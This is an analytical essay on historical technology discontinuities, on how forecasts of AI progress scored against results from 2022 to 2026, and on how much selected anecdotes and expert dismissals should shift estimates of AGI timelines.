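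*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that physics made the leap in power unavoidable. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers could not start with a weak bomb and improve it. A commenter objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the power of only ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that even this weapon was very powerful for its weight.

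The Wright brothers' first flight does not appear in the table. Any measure of powered flight was zero before December 1903, so the first flight was infinitely far ahead of the trend. AI Impacts excludes such beginnings because every new kind of machine has one. Later progress was fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and includes only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956, when a British jet broke the record 19 years ahead of the trend.

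Aeroplanes produced their large jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber about four times as fast as the best liner. As Grace explains, the Wrights' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, so if it had had the range to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Because aeroplanes lacked that range, they got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and the first crossing added all those gains in speed to the record at once.

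Rockets also produced jumps in altitude. The V-2 was 120 years ahead of the trend in 1942, but AI Impacts did not consider the trend clear enough to include the jump among the ten. The altitude jumps do not include Sputnik, but they do include pellets fired into space the month it launched, which were 35 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), a case study added after the main count, puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight 23 years ahead of the trend in rocket planes. Giving more weight to the latest rocket plane's rapid progress would put the flight only five years ahead.

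### Selection in the data

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contain at least one jump that is both large and robust. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so this is not a base rate. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. They also offered rewards, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They call their sample "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treat 32 per cent as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

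Even so, this collection is much better than a list of quotations, because the researchers also published the trends in which they found no jump, including several that people had suggested as likely examples. Penicillin did not put American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of their existing downward trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead, but two obscure earlier gins may have been bigger advances.

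To get closer to a base rate, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, and the list includes condoms, hearing aids and bladed weapons as well as aviation and nuclear weapons. Sempere judged most entries by reading their Wikipedia articles. He thought 19 of the 50 had had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of them "big", or 24 per cent of the 50.

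Sempere then guessed that about a third of the 12, or four, would count as large and robust if somebody investigated them as AI Impacts had. An AI Impacts researcher offered a little evidence for this fraction, replying that the project had already studied seven technologies in which Sempere thought a big jump was plausible, and had found large, robust jumps in three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would qualify. Either way, roughly one technology in ten would have had such a jump at some point in its history.

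This is the best available estimate, but it is rough. Sempere admits that his interest in discontinuities may have made him see too many. He also counted the invention of the aeroplane, which AI Impacts' method excludes. The encyclopedia's list also has survivorship bias, since people seldom write the history of a technology that never worked.

### Surprises and jumps

A technology can astonish people even when its metric stays close to the trend. Sputnik alarmed the American press, but its altitude was not ten years ahead of the trend, and eleven years earlier RAND's engineers had already thought a satellite possible. One commenter on Sempere's survey asked whether progress in ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view, and argued that the idea of continuity is nearly useless because most people get no warning from a smooth trend that only a few researchers are watching.

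Insiders can also expect a metric to jump before it does. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a very high initial speed to go far. By Grace's estimate, crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. Ridenour had calculated the required speeds in 1946. The atomic bomb was a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, yet Bush forecast its date to within about half a year.

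So the size of the jump in 1945 is not evidence that experts at the time were surprised. Evidence of surprise has to come from what physicists expected before fission was discovered. Similarly, the smooth record of aeroplane speeds after 1903 does not support Newcomb, who had doubted that there would be any aeroplanes.

Progress in superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, was both surprising and sudden in the 1980s. Since 1911, physicists had been finding materials that superconduct at slightly higher temperatures, and they understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). A ceramic reached roughly that limit in 1986, and another ceramic, YBCO, passed 90 kelvin the following year.

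### Where many people are already trying

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that jumps should be rare in anything many people are working on. It is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of a machine than a good one, so if the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make it first. In a later debate with Yudkowsky, he applied this to the Wrights. He said their machine had to become much better before it was important, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on one. By the time aeroplanes mattered, an industry was steadily improving them.

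AI Impacts' data give this view some support. Its 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for averaged 0.3 each, and none of those jumps was large. The Atlantic record also rose in small steps while shipping lines were competing for it, which AI Impacts counts as weak support. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests the reason is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. But six trends are very few, and YBCO's 140-year jump was in a quantity that physicists had been trying to raise for decades.

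It is also hard to say in advance which fields are crowded. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any jump, a defender of Christiano's view can define the field to include only the successful method and say that hardly anybody was trying it.

Yudkowsky mainly replied that smooth trends exist but often don't help with the question people care about. A technology's capabilities may change abruptly while some underlying quantity rises steadily. He expected that even if AI ended the world, somebody could look back and point to smooth lines leading up to it. To predict the date from those lines, someone would have had to know already where on them the important changes lay, for instance from having watched the same thing happen on other planets.

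The historical cases suggest that this reply is right when forecasters know which threshold to watch for. Rocket engineers could calculate the speed a missile needed to cross an ocean, so a smooth trend in rocket speed was a useful warning. Physicists in 1935 had no such threshold, and the steady improvement of their accelerators, in which AI Impacts found no jumps, did not help them predict fission.

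Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the debate, thought Sempere's 24 per cent was a reasonable probability for a big jump at some point in a field's history. He put the probability of a jump just as AI reaches human level at about 5 per cent or less, because it would have to come at one particular point and so many people were already working on AI. He suspected that Yudkowsky disagreed mainly because Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might differ from existing neural networks as much as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy.

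## Forecasts of AI progress scored against results

Since 2022, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress and later scored them against the results. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do underestimated the pace of progress, though some prominent ones overestimated it. Forecasts of AI's effects on business and public opinion erred in both directions.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules encouraged participants to be accurate and to give reasons that made others more accurate. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

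By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results, three of which were scores on standard tests (benchmarks).

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
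| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. All four results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are not four separate mistakes. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 on the experts'. If the four had to happen together or not at all, that chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts. As with Fermi's ten per cent, one miss at 8.6 per cent is weak evidence of bad judgement.

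The Olympiad question also asked for a year, so it could be settled by 2025 only if AI won gold early. Forecasts that put the medal too soon could not yet have been scored. The benchmark questions don't have this problem because they asked what result AI would reach by a set date.

The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

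Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula. The formulas may look better here than they would on other questions, since many of these were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

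### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed a wider range of forecasts less formally in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

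Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he forecast, more optimistically than most, that the best AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of that benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

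Todd started with his own record, using figures from his March 2025 article and forecasts he had made for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. This limited his freedom to choose which forecasts to include, because he had to count his own misses. The results fell within his range for three of his five panel forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. But he added other people's forecasts in October 2026, when he already knew how they had turned out, and he had argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. His ranking of the groups is therefore less reliable than the tournament's figures, although in both, experts expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did.

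Todd also scored some forecasts before they were due, which can only reveal forecasts that were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July, so that forecast was already too low. Todd's own median was $225 billion, which couldn't be judged too high until the year ended. This bias hardly matters for FrontierMath, where the gap was enormous, but it matters for a claim about "almost everyone".

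Todd says he made these errors because AI progress sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether that would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, suggests that other people did much the same. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which amounts to doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

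Faster estimates were available. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had given Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time as four months, which would give a little over six hours by the end of December, and Todd forecast six hours.

### Thirty years away

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. Their median estimate for AI solving a top unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, although formal validation could take several years. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By that October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

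This is the best modern counterpart to Wilbur Wright's "fifty years", and it is much stronger evidence. A large group of specialists put the event thirty years away, 21 months before it apparently happened. They recorded their answers at the time, and the thirty-year figure comes from the middle of the field rather than from its most pessimistic member. It fits Yudkowsky's claim that experts typically put events far off shortly before they happen.

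The selection problem partly remains, because Todd chose this question from among many in the survey after seeing the result. The example shows that a field can be wrong by decades about a milestone in its own subject, but not how often that happens. The insensitivity claim also requires that the researchers' estimate stayed the same over the years, which one survey cannot show.

Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of doing this by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's remark could already be cited alongside Woolley's "utter bilge" as a mistaken dismissal, but the survey is more informative than either.

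### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Some forecasters did well over the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or the AI Digest newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far from a cross-section of experts.

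| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
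| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted the pace of progress about right on two benchmarks, too slow on two and too fast on one. Their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the eventual result, and those made after it were somewhat above.

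Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges contained the result, so the group was fairly well calibrated about AI's abilities a year ahead. For revenue, only 58 per cent did.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that ends with AI far beyond human ability, erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best AI reached 74.5 per cent. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,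 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

They graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its result, and their overall assessment was unfavorable. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events they thought single most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. Many readers in 2025 thought the scenario absurdly fast, but it proved closer to events than most expert forecasts.

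By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and marked four, all by well-known people, as misses. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by then. Sam Altman had forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth miss was a prediction about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

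The only prediction that came true was the Olympiad gold medal, to which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. But the website says it records the "loudest" predictions about AI, so it has the same selection problem as *The Experts Speak*, although its compilers mostly collect promises.

### Money, jobs and public opinion

Hinton's failed prediction is the most instructive because it conflated what AI could do with what would happen to a profession. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Radiologists still have jobs. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reported that he has since admitted he was wrong about this. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, so even an accurate forecast about the software would not have shown whether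 radiologists would keep their jobs.

Some of the scored forecasts fit the idea that AI's abilities arrive earlier than forecast and its effects later. The AI Digest's respondents expected public concern to reach about three times its actual level. A study reported by Ars Technica and relayed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished programs, because people still had to review all of it.

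Revenue was an exception, because outsiders underestimated it. The AI Digest's respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, but still expected only about half the revenue the three companies reached. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That October, however, OpenAI was reportedly $20 billion short of its own earlier projections.

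Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no big effect on employment or economic output by now. Most of LEAP's panellists expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7 per cent.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks this slower pace will continue. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no company's laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he makes an exception to his wider view of AI for a break from past trends, such as AI improving itself. The last few years cannot test that exception, because employment was responding slowly to AI that could do only parts of many jobs, whereas AGI by definition could do nearly all of the intellectual work.

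### Forecasts of AGI

The only forecasts of AGI itself that have been scored are the few that named a date already past. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. The question relies on Bostrom's judgement because people may not agree on whether AGI has arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, contrasts two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. The institute later announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a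 single exercise in 2024. Cowen's guess looks much closer than Silver's, but whether it has already come true depends on which humans AI has to match.

Forecasts of AGI and of nearby milestones were very far apart in 2026:

| Who | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
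| AI Futures Project | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Christiano's figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel, a podcaster, gave his own figure in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Christiano and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

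LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or roughly 40 per cent, and the odds reach even in the late 2050s. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, so its members may have changed their forecasts since.

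The AI Futures Project has moved its dates. Between about the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers went from late 2029 to November 2027. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for the same event ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

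These forecasters revise their timelines in response to evidence rather than always saying "fifty years", but a forecast that responds quickly to evidence can still be off by a decade. Their surprise in November means that their model had been wrong about something important, and they have not settled what it was.

The scored forecasts have not shown whether people with good short-range records favour early or late AGI. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was well within chance. The 2022 tournament likewise found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with automating all human work.

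In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discuss whether AI could keep improving itself using a fixed supply of computer chips, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than half. No benchmark forecast scored so far covers a period in which AI did most of the research, so the forecasting record can't settle their disagreement.

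## What selected examples can prove about AGI timelines

Scored forecasts cannot yet settle when AGI will arrive, so people who argue about the date still cite Rutherford, the Wrights and fusion. Simple probability is enough to work out how far these examples should change a listener's mind. That depends on whether they are cited to show that technologies can arrive earlier than expected, that they often do, or that experts sound much the same whether a technology is near or far.

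### Five stories out of 2,000 technologies

One sound example, such as Newcomb's article of October 1903, is enough to refute the belief that leading experts always see a technology coming. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird allows that many people may have an unspoken assumption that experts are almost certainly right. The article should change those people's minds a good deal, but it has little to teach anyone who already thought experts were fallible.

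However, the case doesn't show how often technologies arrive earlier than experts expected. Suppose history contains 2,000 technologies important enough for experts to have had opinions about them. If 1 per cent arrived surprisingly early, there are about 20 such cases, and if 20 per cent did, there are about 400. A writer who wants five good stories will almost certainly find them at either rate. The likelihood ratio of the five stories, meaning how much more probable they are at the higher rate than at the lower one, is therefore about 1, so they should barely change a listener's estimate of the rate.

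Five technologies drawn at random would be much stronger evidence if all of them turned out to be early surprises. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, at the higher rate, and 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, at the lower, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2 million. The main problem is therefore how the cases were selected, rather than how few there are. A commenter on Aird's post pointed out that someone with no idea what a gram is would learn a great deal from weighing one random jelly baby. This holds as long as nobody has picked out the heaviest one in the packet.

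Yudkowsky had described this problem ten years before he wrote about fire alarms. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), he imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who could inspect the whole box would count the stamp in its favour, but one who has only the arguer's word has to ask what the arguer would have mentioned if the box were empty, and he might have mentioned the stamp then too.

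The ratio of 1 depends on good stories being plentiful. Suppose only one early surprise in ten left behind a famous name and a short quotation. At the 1 per cent rate, we would expect about two usable stories in all of history, with only about a 5 per cent chance of five or more. Finding that many would favour the higher rate by about 20 to 1. Supporters of the frequency claim could use this argument, but at the higher rate there should be about 40 usable stories. Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all drew from the same set of four, and Aird found those murky. He suggests that this may be weak evidence that clear cases are hard to find, though it is very weak if the three writers simply took their cases from one another.

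Arithmetic also gives some support to Kokotajlo's reply to Aird that cherry-picking matters less when there are few cherries. Suppose that aircraft and nuclear weapons are both on a list of the 100 most important technologies, and that both count as early surprises. If 1 per cent of technologies were early surprises, such a list would contain two or more about 26 per cent of the time. At a rate of 20 per cent, it nearly always would. If the list is fair, finding at least two surprises would therefore turn even odds between the two rates into nearly four to one in favour of the higher rate. Kokotajlo also suggested the sudden jumps collected by AI Impacts as a better sample. The researchers chose those because they broke a trend, not because experts had failed to predict them, so it would be worth looking up what experts had expected before each one.

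### What a dismissal is worth

Someone who hears an expert call AGI decades away needs to know how much to lower the chance that it is near. Take 1,000 technologies, of which 100 will arrive within five years, so that the chance for any one of them is 10 per cent before anybody asks an expert. Suppose experts say "decades away" about 95 per cent of the 900 distant ones, which makes 855. Bayes' rule then gives the answer, once somebody supplies the figure in the left-hand column:

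| How often experts say "decades away" about near technologies | Near technologies they dismiss | All technologies they dismiss | Chance that a dismissed technology arrives within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 950 | 10% |
| 70% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and experts call 95 per cent of technologies that won't arrive by then "decades away". If they say the same of 95 per cent of those that will, their opinion carries no information about timing. If they say it of 70 per cent, Yudkowsky is right that technologies very often seem decades away five years before they arrive. Yet 92 per cent of the dismissals are also right, in the sense that the technology does not arrive within five years, and a listener should lower the estimated chance only from 10 per cent to 7.6. If they say it of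 just 10 per cent, the same dismissal should reduce the listener's estimate by nearly nine-tenths.

The stories about Wright and Fermi are consistent with every row. Even in the bottom row, experts dismiss ten of every thousand technologies shortly before they arrive, which gives someone collecting such stories more than enough examples. Anecdotes therefore can't establish which row is correct.

Other evidence can help a little. The same calculation with figures from Japan's 1971 survey gives roughly 3 to 4 per cent, though the experts in that survey were judging a twenty-year span.

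Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) also contains non-historical evidence that forecasts are insensitive to how far away AGI really is. He cites a survey in which Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 121 years when the question was about "occupations", but after 44 years among a random subset asked about "tasks" instead. A commenter attributed the gap to question order, because the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several easier milestones and may have felt bound to put the last one later. Either way, a forecast that shifts by 77 years depending on how the question is asked cannot be closely tracking the real distance.

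Yudkowsky tells another story about a conference panel, most of whose members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One was confident that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60 per cent to 80–90 per cent. Within months, a paper reported 70 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that the panel's estimate of "decades" did not come from a model of how the field progresses, because the panel could have used such a model to make many predictions about the next two years. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single panel that he chose to describe.

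A listener learns more when experts stop saying "decades away". In the 70 per cent row, they decline to say it about 30 near technologies and 45 distant ones, so a technology they decline to describe that way has a 30 in 75, or 40 per cent, chance of being near.

This matters because opinion about AGI has shifted so far. Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), reports that the average forecast on Metaculus of the wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. He also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT a "long" timeline meant no sign of AGI in the next thirty years, and that many people who hold one now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. Whether the shift justifies a figure as high as 40 per cent depends on how rarely experts talk this way about technologies that are in fact distant.

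### Surprise without a mistake

Someone rolling a die can be surprised without having made a mistake. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Just before the last roll, he still expects to need 20 more. He knows in advance that this will happen, but he can't do anything about it.

If a technology has a steady 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 1/0.02, or fifty years, however many years have already passed. The chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. So if 25 inventors each correctly estimate an expected wait of fifty years for a different technology, on average one of them will see it arrive within two years and will seem as badly wrong as Wilbur Wright.

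One such surprise therefore does not prove bias. Five out of 25 would be good evidence of it, since luck alone would produce that many only about three times in a thousand, but only if someone had listed the 25 beforehand. The phrase "fifty years" can also mislead, because fifty is the average wait. Half of all waits end within about 34 years, and a few very long ones pull the average up.

One commenter objected that people can learn more about AI by studying it, which they cannot do with a die. Others replied that Garrabrant was only describing what uncertainty looks like before the 1 appears. The objection is a good one for any technology whose remaining steps people can see, such as satellites after 1946.

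Nobody knows the yearly chance that a real technology will arrive, and this makes honest forecasters look even worse. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year of AI research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI, so each year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance.

The simplest version of this is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the rule's starting probability is far too high. Under the rule, the researchers who founded the field in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Davidson replaced the 2 with a much larger number to reflect how rarely anyone succeeds right away. If the chance in the first year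 is 1/300, 65 years of failure lower it to 1/365.

Repeated failure can reasonably lead a forecaster to expect a longer wait. Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar country first puts the chance of rain on any day at one in 50, then lowers that estimate with each dry day. After ten dry days, his median forecast of the wait for rain has grown from 49 days to 59. His forecast is longest on the day before it rains. Bohr's growing pessimism about atomic energy in the 1930s may have been partly of this kind, and if so it was reasonable even though it was badly timed.

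### Which past technologies resemble AGI

Davidson got his figure of 1/300 by comparing AGI with four reference classes, and people disagree most about which classes to use. The last column below shows the results of his method with each year as one trial.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/3,000 and 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
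| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 9%, perhaps below 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, after allowing for growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. These figures are now out of date because he deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to AGI, which is now most of the useful evidence. In 2022 Epoch AI could still list the method's high near-term chances as a weakness, because AI systems were not nearly as capable as AGI.

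The table is still useful because it shows how little the classes settle. The widest range, a factor of more than 20, comes from different readings of a single class. Davidson considers that class the most relevant, and his record for it consists of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He admits that a list of successful fields suffers from selection bias and tries to adjust for it. Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with quite different goals, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Even that class contains a success, since their examples also include flying to the Moon.

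People who tell anecdotes also choose a reference class, usually without defending it. Citing Rutherford suggests that AGI requires something like the discovery of fission, while citing fusion suggests that the principle is known and the engineering will take generations. Either comparison might be right, but only facts about AI can show whether it is.

One feature to look for is the number of ways a technology could succeed. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern argues that pessimists fix on a single scenario for how something must happen, when only one of many paths needs to work. If a path has five steps, each with an even chance of working, the whole path works about 3 per cent of the time, but with 20 such independent paths, at least one works 47 per cent of the time.

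Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with charged particles was a poor way to produce energy, but neutrons later succeeded. Gwern's argument for early AGI is weakest where it assumes that the paths to AGI are independent. Fusion researchers have tried rings, lasers and many other devices, but all of them have to keep extremely hot fuel together for long enough, so a difficulty with one is often a difficulty with the rest. Anyone who uses Gwern's argument should say how different the paths to AGI are.

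### Sceptics who are nearly always right

Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" explains why a sceptic's good record of dismissing new technologies can be worthless. Mowshowitz quotes much of it in his reply, *Rock is Strong*. In one example, a security guard hears noises at night, finds that it is always the wind, and stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. In another, some advisers to the queen of a volcanic island study the lava, while others secretly rely on a rock with a message that there is no eruption. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident, so only the rock's followers are left when the volcano erupts after five hundred years.

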